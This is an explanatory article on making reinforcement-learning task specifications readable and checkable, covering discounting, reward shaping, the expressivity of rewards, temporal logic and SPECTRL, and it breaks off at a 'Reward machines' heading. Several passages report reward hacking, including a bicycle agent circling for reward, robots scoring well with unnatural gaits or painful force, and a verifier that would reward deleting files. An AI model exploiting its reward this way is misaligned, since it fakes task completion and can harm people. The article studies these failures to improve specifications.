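# Interpretable and Verifiable Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning

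## What a task specification is, and why it should be both readable and checkable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use the method on robots, game-playing programs and language models. The method does not supply the task, so someone has to state what the agent should do in a form that a computer can turn into numbers. The agent then learns to do whatever that statement rewards, including things its author never intended.

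A task specification states which behaviour is acceptable and which is not, or ranks behaviour from better to worse. People need to be able to read it so they can judge whether it describes the task they want done. A computer needs to be able to check behaviour against it, often millions of times during training and again before deployment. Meeting both needs is difficult because statements precise enough for a computer to check tend to be hard for people to follow.

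### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model an agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is one sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Likewise, a Markov reward depends only on the latest transition.

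*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with four states. The agent begins in a start state and should reach a goal, where it then stays. One action leads directly to the goal half the time and to a dead end the other half. The other action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step. The reward is 1 for every step at the goal and 0 everywhere else.

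Comparing the gambling policy with the waiting policy takes a single score for each. The standard score is the expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, offers a helpful way to picture γ: imagine that at every step the whole process may stop for good, with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 the agent faces a one-in-ten chance of that at each step, so it has reason to hurry.

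In the four-state example, the expected return is γ / (2(1 − γ)) for gambling and εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)) for waiting. With ε = 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Probability of ever reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 4.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 4.3 | 89.9 | 1 |

At γ = 0.9, the policy that ends in the dead end half the time has a higher return than the one that always reaches the goal, but at γ = 0.99 the order reverses. The reward function and the plain description "reach the goal" are the same in both columns. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, although few people reading the reward function would think to look for it.

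### One number with two jobs

Suppose a warehouse robot must travel from a dock to a shelf and back without ever entering a forbidden zone, such as an aisle where people work. The most direct reward is 1 for a completed round trip that avoided the zone, and 0 otherwise. This reward is faithful to the task, but a robot that begins by moving at random will almost never complete the trip, so it will almost never receive a signal to learn from. Engineers usually reward progress as well, giving the robot a little for each metre towards the shelf and a little more for arriving there.

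At that point the reward function serves a second purpose. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit Jonathan Sorg with distinguishing between using a reward to define the task and using it to provide the "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Jothimurugan and colleagues criticise reward engineering for conflating the two. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats balancing them as a central theme of the field, since an added reward should speed up learning without changing what the agent ultimately optimises.

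Using one reward both to state the task and to guide learning makes it harder to read, even when this causes no other problem. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, plotted rewards for a small grid world. A reward of 1 on one corner square and 0 elsewhere needs no explanation. They then added a guidance term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores each state s by its distance from the goal and s′ is the next state. Terms of this form, known as potential-based shaping, provably leave the ordering of policies unchanged. But the added term filled the plot with numbers, and Jenner and Gleave call the result "much harder to understand". They didn't test this with readers, but it is plausible, because a reader has to work out that most of the numbers cancel along any path.

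Other forms of guidance can change the task. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show with a three-state example how little this takes. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which it can leave only with a small probability ε per step. It then passes through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to a final state with a large reward M, before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose a designer then tries to encourage the agent by changing the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 1, which is a twentieth of M. Under the new reward, staying in that state earns 1 per step, while cycling earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays,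 which under the original reward averages −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The example depends on the final state being hard to revisit and the intermediate one being easy to occupy, and Marklund and colleagues have proved the effect only for this environment.

Such outcomes are called reward hacking, which means earning high reward without doing the intended task. In a well-known case from 1998 with the same cause, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute wanted an agent to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal. Potential-based shaping would have prevented this, because it subtracts about as much reward for moving away from the goal as it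 gives for moving towards it.

More recent rewards have similar flaws. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined methods in which language models write reward code, train a policy on it and revise the code. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The two human raters judged all nine unnatural, but both were co-authors of the paper. Stronger evidence comes from two policies that the team scripted by hand, which hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place and scored about as well. Since these policies were never trained, the fault must lie in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training process. In another suite, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm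 with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Interpretable, verifiable, valid

A specification is interpretable to a given reader if that reader can correctly predict which behaviour it accepts. The test is to show the reader the specification and some examples of behaviour, ask which ones it accepts, and count the errors. Whether a careful reader would have spotted the backwards hop in the reward code therefore depends on who the reader is. A reward function may be interpretable to the engineer who wrote it but opaque to the warehouse manager.

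Much of the literature uses "interpretable" more loosely. In *STL*, a study of how people read a formal language called signal temporal logic, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) observe that researchers tend to call a specification interpretable when its symbols have meanings attached and it is not too long. They ask instead how well people can use a formula to predict behaviour, and "which humans are we referring to?" Properties that a computer can measure, such as how few transitions carry a reward, are at best proxies for readability. Jenner and Gleave use sparsity and smoothness this way, and say that each is sufficient for readability in some cases but never necessary.

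A specification is verifiable if a defined procedure can decide whether a trajectory, an output or a policy meets it. For one trajectory, this can be as simple as checking a log to see whether the robot reached the shelf, came back and stayed out of the zone. A policy is harder to check because it can produce many different trajectories. In the four-state example, the gamble yields a perfect run half the time, so a single good run is weak evidence that the policy meets its specification. The specification of a policy therefore usually includes a probability. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give the example of reaching a set of target states with probability at least 0.95. They break such a requirement into smaller ones for separately trained parts, and prove that if every part meets its own requirement, the assembled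 system meets the overall one. Checking such a requirement by testing alone takes many runs. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten fails the 0.95 requirement, but it still has about a 12% chance of passing twenty independent test runs in a row.

None of this shows that the specification was the right one. Validation means checking the specification against what its author intended, and it cannot be fully automatic because that intention is not formally written down anywhere. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward so that a learning agent, Bob, will pursue it. A computer can compare Bob's behaviour with the reward, but only Alice can judge whether the reward matches what she had in mind, and she may not know what that was until she sees a run she dislikes.

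The obvious way to validate a reward is to train a policy on it and watch how it behaves. Jenner and Gleave point out that this is resource-intensive, and that a poor policy could be due to either a wrong reward or failed training. Reading the specification avoids both problems if the reader can predict from it how a policy will behave, which is the practical reason for wanting interpretability.

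The same gap appears in agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that produces training tasks for these agents. Each task has a plain-language instruction and a verifier, a small program that determines whether the agent earns its reward. Every verifier must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference solution. This is a sensible check, but a faulty verifier can still pass it. If the instruction is "rename the file and leave the others alone", a verifier that only looks for the new name passes, but it would also reward an agent that deleted everything else in the folder. The pipeline therefore has a separate stage that checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

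### The robot's task, stated three ways

The warehouse manager would probably write, "Go to the shelf, come back to the dock, and stay out of the forbidden zone." Anyone can read this, and most people would agree on whether most runs satisfy it. They would disagree about some runs, such as one where the robot's arm swings over the painted line or one where the robot takes nine hours to come back. No exact procedure can settle these cases from the sentence alone, because it has no definition of entering the zone and no time limit.

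An engineer might write a reward instead: 20 for reaching the shelf, 20 for getting back to the dock, minus 0.1 for every step, and minus 5 for every step inside the zone. A Markov reward over the robot's position cannot express this, because the same stretch of floor belongs to both the outward trip and the return. The engineer has to add a flag to the state that records whether the robot has been to the shelf. A computer can then score any run. Suppose the way around the zone takes 200 steps and the way through it takes 80, two of them inside. Leaving discounting aside, the safe run scores 40 − 20 = 20 and the trespassing run scores 40 − 8 − 10 = 22, so the robot will learn to trespass. Doubling the penalty to 10 fixes this in this warehouse, but fails in a larger one where the detour adds more than 200 steps. The manager said "never", but the reward only penalizes steps inside the zone,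 and whether the penalty keeps the robot out depends on the floor plan.

Specialists have trouble with such weights too. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preference for each pair. Five of them also saw the total their weights gave each clip after every change. These five made about 50 adjustments each, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The standard error was also 20 points, which is consistent with one participant's agent always succeeding and the other four always failing. The other six participants also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall.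 They made about 44 adjustments each, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The groups are tiny, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the five without the score could see every number in the reward and check it against examples, and most of them still could not tell what behavior it would produce.

The remaining option is a logical formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a warehouse robot themselves and write its task as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o": at some point the robot is at the target g, and at no point is it at an obstacle o. For the round trip the formula becomes

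Eventually (shelf and Eventually dock) and Always not zone.

The formula's basic parts, "shelf", "dock" and "zone", are atomic propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the current state. Given a record of which ones held at each step, a short program can decide whether a finished run satisfies the formula. The trespassing run fails in every warehouse, however long the detour, so the formula preserves the manager's "never". The natural score for a policy is the probability that a run satisfies the formula. In the four-state example, with "Eventually goal" as the formula, waiting scores 1 and gambling scores 0.5, and there is no discount factor to choose.

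The formula still leaves some things unspecified. It accepts a robot that returns to the dock and then drives off again, and it sets no deadline. It also relies on a sensor or a piece of code to decide when "zone" is true, so the engineer still has to resolve the question about the swinging arm there. A yes or no at the end of a run gives a learner little guidance, so an engineer who wants to train on the formula will have to add intermediate rewards back in some form.

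Jothimurugan and colleagues call specifications of this kind "more intuitive and precise" than rewards. They are precise because the rules of the logic determine which runs satisfy the formula. Whether they are intuitive depends on the readers, and the early evidence is discouraging, since participants in a study by Siu and colleagues judged such specifications correctly only 45% of the time. A reader who misjudges a formula is arguably worse off than one who is shown a page of weights, because the formula looks so much like the sentence it replaced.

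In practice, a project tends to have two versions of its task specification. People discuss and approve a sentence, and the machine applies a formula, reward or test program. Where the two differ, training follows the machine's version. Can people keep the two versions in agreement, and how would they find out when they no longer match?

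## Choosing a language: what rewards, automata and logic can express

The machine-readable version of a task can match the sentence people approved only if its language can express the task. Some languages cannot express some tasks, however careful the wording, so a designer first has to choose between a plain reward, a reward with memory, a logical formula and several less familiar options.

The usual reason for not worrying about this choice is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward, that the agent receives. If that is right, every task can be expressed as a reward, even when a designer has failed to find one.

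### What counts as a task

Nobody can test the hypothesis without saying what a task is. Abel and colleagues split the problem of Alice and Bob into two questions: what task does Alice have in mind, and which signal can convey it to Bob? They treat reward as an answer to the second question only. That leaves them needing a way to describe tasks without mentioning reward, and they offer three:

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts every policy into good or bad.
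- An ordering of policies. Alice might pick out some great policies, some good ones and some to avoid strictly, and not care about the rest.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice compares individual runs of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within twenty.

Defining a task by its single best policy leaves out too much, though it would be simpler. In a textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies the best behaviour but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. This definition also makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. The designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do and −1 otherwise, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, but must already have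 the policy to write that reward.

In practice, a reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the agent usually ends up with a suboptimal one.

### Three good policies out of four

Abel and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions to show that a clear task can be impossible to express with any Markov reward. The example can be pictured as a warehouse robot that shuttles endlessly between the dock and the shelf, and at each end either scans its load or skips the scan. The manager wants a scan at one end or both. Of the four possible policies, three are acceptable (scan at both ends, at the dock only, or at the shelf only) and one is not (never scan).

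Let d be the reward a policy earns at each visit to the dock and s the reward it earns at each visit to the shelf. Starting from the dock, its return is (d + γs) / (1 − γ²). Scanning at both ends and scanning only at the dock have equal returns only if a scan at the shelf earns the same reward as a skip there. Scanning at both ends and scanning only at the shelf have equal returns only if the same is true at the dock. Scanning then never changes the return, so any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the policy of never scanning optimal.

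A designer can avoid this problem by requiring only that every acceptable policy score higher than the unacceptable one, which Abel and colleagues count as a weaker way of expressing the task. A reward of 1 for each scan and 0 for each skip meets this requirement. At γ = 0.9, the policies score 10, 5.3, 4.7 and 0. However, the manager did not care whether the robot scanned once or twice, and this reward makes it scan twice, which changes the task if scans drain the battery.

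The weaker standard does not always help. Suppose the manager wants a scan at exactly one end. Together, the two good policies use each of the four rewards once, and so do the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the good policies cannot both beat both bad ones. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor or the way actions move the agent does not help either. They find the same problem with "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

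Such cases are not rare in small environments. The team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, usually in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so the exact shares mean little outside the experiment.

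Alice can at least check whether any reward expresses her task. Given the environment and a list of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' test computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards. The test then lists the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return and every fringe policy a return lower by some margin. If the largest possible margin is above zero, the method has found a suitable reward; otherwise, none exists. Checking the fringe is enough because changing a bad policy one state at a time can improve it until it is optimal, and this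 sequence of changes must include a fringe policy.

The test runs in time polynomial in the size of its input, but that input is a list of policies, and a robot with four moves on 100 squares has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. The rewards it returns can be any numbers, which makes them much harder for a person to read than rewards made of zeros and ones. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable reward with only a few possible values exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The test's answer also holds only for the environments Alice supplied. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

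When the test succeeds, it can show that a familiar reward specifies slightly different behavior from what the designer wants. In the grid with the fire, the team made the agent slip sideways 35% of the time and chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, these policies steer at right angles to it and rely on a slip to make progress. With the constructed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them. The textbook reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to policies that were similar but not identical to the chosen ones.

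### What memory repairs

The round trip to the shelf has the same problem as the scanning task: the right move depends on what the robot did before. In a corridor with three squares (the dock, a middle square and the shelf), a robot in the middle square should move toward the shelf if it is outbound and toward the dock if it is returning. A deterministic policy that depends only on position makes the same choice both times, so it either never reaches the shelf or never gets back. Yet for any Markov reward on position, some policy of this kind is optimal, so a robot that never completes the trip can collect at least as much reward as one that does. For instance, a robot can collect a reward for being at the dock without ever leaving it.

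Adding the flag from the earlier warehouse example, which records whether the robot has been to the shelf, fixes this and gives the corridor six states instead of three. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it arrives at the dock with the flag on, and the flag then resets. This reward is Markov again because it depends only on the latest transition, and the policy can choose different actions in the middle square on the way to the shelf and on the way back.

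*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) gives the general construction, which turns each condition on the history into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events occur. The new environment state combines the old one with the current state of every automaton, and the agent receives the reward for a condition when that condition's automaton reaches an accepting state. A reward machine applies the same idea using a finite-state machine that outputs rewards. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) relies on a proof that the environment's state and the machine's state together make the task Markov.

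The same trick also works for the scanning task. If the state records whether the robot scanned at its last stop, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot makes the opposite choice at the current stop.

Adding memory to a reward enlarges the state space and makes the reward harder to read. Each independent yes-or-no flag doubles the number of states, so tracking ten errands that can be done in any order takes 1,024 copies of the warehouse's states. People reading the reward also have to read the rule that switches each flag. That is manageable when a person wrote the rule, but some rules are learned from data. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) considers an agent that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. The agent does not know this condition, so it records its runs and learns an automaton that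 separates those that earned a reward from those that did not. The automaton may work well, but someone then has to work out what its states stand for.

### Seventeen languages compared

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that adding memory to rewards, as reward machines do, is not enough to express every objective. They compare 17 ways of stating an objective by the orderings of policies each can produce. One language is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

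Five languages are mutually incomparable, since each can express an ordering that none of the other four can. They are reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually"), limit average reward, regularised reinforcement learning and a family called outer nonlinear Markov rewards.

An LTL formula is either true or false of each run. Three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment produce three runs, so at least two of them must tie, and a formula cannot rank a fast robot above a slow one and both above a robot that never arrives. Rewards can express this ranking. But discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, change only slightly when a policy changes slightly, whereas the probability of satisfying a formula can jump. If a robot that runs forever has even a one-in-a-million chance of entering the zone at each step, it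 will almost surely enter eventually, so its probability of satisfying "never enter the zone" drops from 1 to 0.

Limit average reward scores the average reward per step over an endless run. This score can also jump, but it ignores any finite beginning. A robot that wrecks a rack on its first trip and then works flawlessly scores the same as one that works flawlessly from the start. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities in each state, so it can favour randomness for its own sake.

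Outer nonlinear Markov rewards apply a function to a policy's expected return, so they can express a threshold. Engineers routinely write requirements like the earlier one, to reach the target with probability at least 0.95. This requirement needs a threshold if the manager has no preference among policies that meet it. Languages that score each run and average the scores, including reward machines and LTL, cannot express that indifference. If successful runs score higher than failures, a policy that succeeds 99% of the time outranks one that succeeds 96% of the time, even though both meet the requirement.

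Some languages are more expressive than all five, and the most general lists an ordering of policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can optimise objectives written in these languages in general, though they have not proved it. Ordinary rewards are easy to optimise because the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so an algorithm can improve a policy one decision at a time. An arbitrary ranking of policies has no such structure. One of the more expressive multi-objective languages needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to express everything it can. A task with 100 squares and four moves would need 40,000 reward functions.

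A language can also be expressive without helping a reader understand the task. One language in the comparison adds up ordinary rewards over a run and then applies an arbitrary function to the total. It can match any scoring of runs, because a designer can choose rewards that give every run a different total and then use the function as a lookup table from totals to scores. Since those rewards serve only to tell runs apart, a person reading them would learn nothing about the task.

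The comparison covers only policies that act on the current state, and some of the results change when policies can also use the history. It also gives LTL a proposition for every transition, which leaves out the work of connecting words like "zone" to what a robot senses.

### Trade-offs, gambles and the way back

Skalse and Abate study which familiar kinds of task a single Markov reward can express. They prove that it can express a task with several objectives only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives.

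Suppose a robot serves two customers and the manager judges a policy by whichever customer does worse. One policy delivers 10 parcels to the first customer and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third delivers 4 to each. The manager ranks the third highest. A weighted sum with equal weights scores each lopsided policy 25% above the fair one, and with any other positive weights one of them leads by a larger percentage. The same theorem rules out strict priorities, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, and tasks that maximise one quantity while keeping another above a floor, except in degenerate cases. The penalty of 5 per step in the forbidden zone failed because a weighted sum has to include an exchange rate between trespassing and time, and the manager's "never" didn't set one.

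Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. A manager may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a utility function that flattens out as the total reward grows. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function over all possible runs. The only changes a Markov reward can make to the total while preserving its ordering of runs are rescaling it and adding a constant. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward does not record that. A designer may find a workaround for one environment, but this takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and the workaround may fail in another.

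Memory solves the risk problem if the state contains the running total, because the designer can then set the reward at each step to the change in utility. This takes much more memory than a flag, since the total may have very many possible values. Memory doesn't help with the two-customer problem, because the manager's rule applies to averages over many runs, which can't be found in the record of a single run.

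Skalse and Abate add tasks about what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. "You should always be able to return to the start" forbids the robot from driving into an aisle it cannot leave, but does not require it to return. A reward can express this in any one known environment, but the designer has to work out by hand which states have a way back. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses such a task in every environment. LTL cannot express such tasks either, because its formulas describe only what happens along a run. Computation tree logic, which describes the branching futures open to an agent, can express many of them.

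Even when a single reward cannot express a task, a designer may still be able to train an agent on it. Specialised learning algorithms exist for several of these tasks, including strict priorities, floors and some forms of risk aversion.

### The case for reward

The most careful defence of reward comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from preferences between histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Then they ask what those preferences must be like for a Markov reward to capture them. Their answer is five axioms, of which the first four are the classical conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

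1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
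5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The classical axioms alone guarantee a utility u for each history. The fifth makes it break into steps. Set the utility of the empty history to zero and call the utility of a single transition r(t). Comparing any history h with the empty one then gives

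u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is a Markov reward with a discount that can vary from one transition to another. The converse holds too, so preferences that break any of the axioms have no such reward. Bowling and colleagues have also published the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

The fifth axiom explains the earlier failures rather well. It allows an earlier step to weaken a later preference but never to reverse it. When the robot must scan at exactly one end, skipping at the shelf is better than scanning there if the robot scanned at the dock, and worse if it didn't. Adding memory removes the conflict because reaching the shelf after a scan and reaching it after a skip become different states.

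A limit on an average violates independence instead. Suppose the manager allows an average of one step inside the zone per trip. Route A earns 10 and never enters the zone, while route B earns 20 but spends two steps there, so only A meets the limit. Now let the robot stay at the dock on a random half of its trips, earning nothing. A's average earnings fall to 5 and B's to 10, but B now averages one step in the zone, so it meets the limit and becomes the better choice. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. They have a point, since a manager would probably be surprised that idle trips can offset time in the zone. But engineers often use limits on averages, and telling a designer that such a limit is not a proper goal does little to help them specify it.

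Completeness is harder to accept. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that writing a Markov reward commits the goal to all five axioms, which excludes values that a person cannot compare. Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman and colleagues on the difficulty of putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". A manager may be unable to say how many late parcels are as bad as one near miss with a worker, but the reward will still imply a number.

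The theorem also shows only that a reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it, but someone has to supply the preferences. With 100 positions and four actions, the procedure sorts about 800 short histories from worst to best, then finds for each one an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. By comparison, the practitioners who tuned Lunar Lander's rewards struggled with only eight weights. Because the discount may vary by transition, the specification can also contain two numbers for each transition, a reward and a discount, instead of one. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a plain sum of rewards is enough only when preferences satisfy a further axiom, called additivity.

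The reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, provided the state contains enough memory. When a reward can't express a goal, the reason is often that the state lacks a variable recording some past event. Adding that variable doesn't make the reward's numbers easier for a person to interpret.

### Which language for which task

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to the syntax of a sentence and the preferences it induces to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two rewards that look different can induce the same preferences. They list eleven goal languages with the computations each supports and the goals each can express. They do not assess readability, and there is little evidence on it apart from experiments such as Siu and colleagues' study of logical formulas. The estimates below of how hard each language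 is to read are therefore inferences from what a person would have to work out to predict the agent's behaviour.

Most real tasks need more than one row of the table. The warehouse manager wants the robot to make a round trip, stay out of a forbidden zone and, presumably, work fairly quickly. A formula can state the first two requirements and a reward can express the third, with the formula taking strict priority.

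| Kind of task | Language that fits | Cost in reading | Cost in checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-offs at fixed rates, such as time against energy | Markov reward | The reader has to add up weights and discounts over a whole run | Low for one run; comparing policies takes averages over many |
| Steps in order, or conditions on the past | Reward machine, or a reward with added memory | The reader has to know what each flag or machine state records | The checker has to track the memory along with the run |
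| "Always", "never" and "eventually", with no trade-offs | LTL | Formulas are short but easy to misjudge | Each run passes or fails, but a finite log may not settle a claim about an endless run |
| A good long-run rate | Limit average reward | Low, if the reader remembers that early mistakes do not count | Runs must be long |
| One quantity as high as possible, with a limit on another | Constrained objective | Low, since each quantity keeps its own units, though averages can mislead | Each limit needs its own estimate over many runs |
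| Strict priorities | Lexicographic objective | Low | Estimates almost never tie exactly, so someone must decide what counts as a tie |
| Success with at least a given probability | Threshold on a policy's score | Low for the threshold, plus the cost of reading the score | Many runs, especially close to the threshold |
| Avoiding gambles | Utility function over a run's total | The reader has to interpret a curve as well as the rewards | The checker needs the spread of totals as well as their average |
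| Keeping a way back open | Computation tree logic, or a reward that depends on a model of the environment | The reader has to think about what could happen as well as what does | A log is not enough; the checker needs a model of what the agent could reach |

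## Writing the task in temporal logic or as a reward machine

Specifying the warehouse robot's round trip requires a language that can refer to earlier steps, such as a temporal logic or a reward machine. A temporal formula states what must be true of a run, while a reward machine lists the stages of a task and the reward for moving between them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL as declarative and reward machines as procedural.

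Temporal logic formulas and reward machines both take a trace of the run as input. A labelling function determines which atomic propositions are true in each state, and the trace lists them as a sequence of sets, such as {dock}, { }, {shelf}, { }, {dock}. The empty sets mark steps where "shelf", "dock" and "zone" are all false. We assume for now that the labels are always correct.

### Linear temporal logic

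LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions, "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two operators about time, X and U. The other operators are shorthand.

| Formula | Name | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step t + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step j, at t or later, and φ is true at every step from t to just before j |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at t or at some later step (short for "true U φ") |
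| G φ | always | φ is true at t and at every later step (short for ¬F¬φ) |

"Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) work as they do in ordinary logic. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, give some examples from a game. An instruction to stay in the shed at night until daylight becomes G(is_night → at_shelter). The English sentence contains "until", but the formula doesn't need it because it checks each step separately. An instruction to collect wood and iron in any order and then use the factory becomes

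F(got_wood ∧ F used_factory) ∧ F(got_iron ∧ F used_factory).

Even if the two halves refer to different visits to the factory, the later visit always comes after both materials have been collected.

The warehouse task is F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬zone. A reader can check it by hand by evaluating each part at every step, starting with the innermost, and then reading off the whole formula's value at step 0.

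| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the passing run | dock | – | shelf | – | dock |
| F dock | true | true | true | true | true |
| shelf ∧ F dock | false | false | true | false | false |
| F(shelf ∧ F dock) | true | true | true | false | false |
| G ¬zone | true | true | true | true | true |

Both halves are true at step 0, so the run passes. If the robot instead cuts through the zone at step 3, the first three rows of truth values stay the same, because they depend only on "shelf" and "dock", which don't change. But G ¬zone becomes false at steps 0 to 3, so the run fails.

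LTL was designed for runs that never end. Robots' logs do end, so many designers use LTLf, which has the same syntax but applies to finite traces. In LTLf, X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. Other changes in meaning are easier to miss. Over an endless run, G F dock ("always eventually dock") requires the robot to keep returning to the dock forever. Over a finite log, it requires only that the robot be at the dock at the last step. "Eventually dock" is true at the last step only if the robot is there then, which also makes it true at every earlier step.

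### SPECTRL

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduced SPECTRL, a smaller language that avoids some of this nesting. It has four constructs, listed below, where b is a condition on a single state.

- "Eventually b" requires the run to reach a state where b is true.
- "φ Ensuring b" requires the run to satisfy φ, with b true at every step.
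- "φ₁; φ₂" requires a point that splits the run into an earlier part satisfying φ₁ and a later part satisfying φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" requires the run to satisfy at least one of the two.

The grammar has no "not", so the designer defines a condition "clear" that is true outside the zone. The round trip is then

(Eventually shelf; Eventually dock) Ensuring clear.

In the passing run, a split after step 2 works because steps 0 to 2 include the shelf, steps 3 and 4 include the dock, and every step is clear. In the failing run, the same split works for the visits, but step 3 is not clear. No other split helps, because "Ensuring" covers the whole run. The brackets matter because if "Ensuring clear" applied only to "Eventually dock", the robot could cross the zone on its way to the shelf.

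This reads much like the manager's sentence, but its meaning depends on how the words are defined. The original definition, as printed, does not count the final state of a run, so the passing run above would fail because its log ends just as the robot arrives. It would pass if the robot stayed at the dock for one more step. The 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues does count the final state. A reader who knows only the English meaning of "eventually" cannot tell which definition applies.

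### Reward machines

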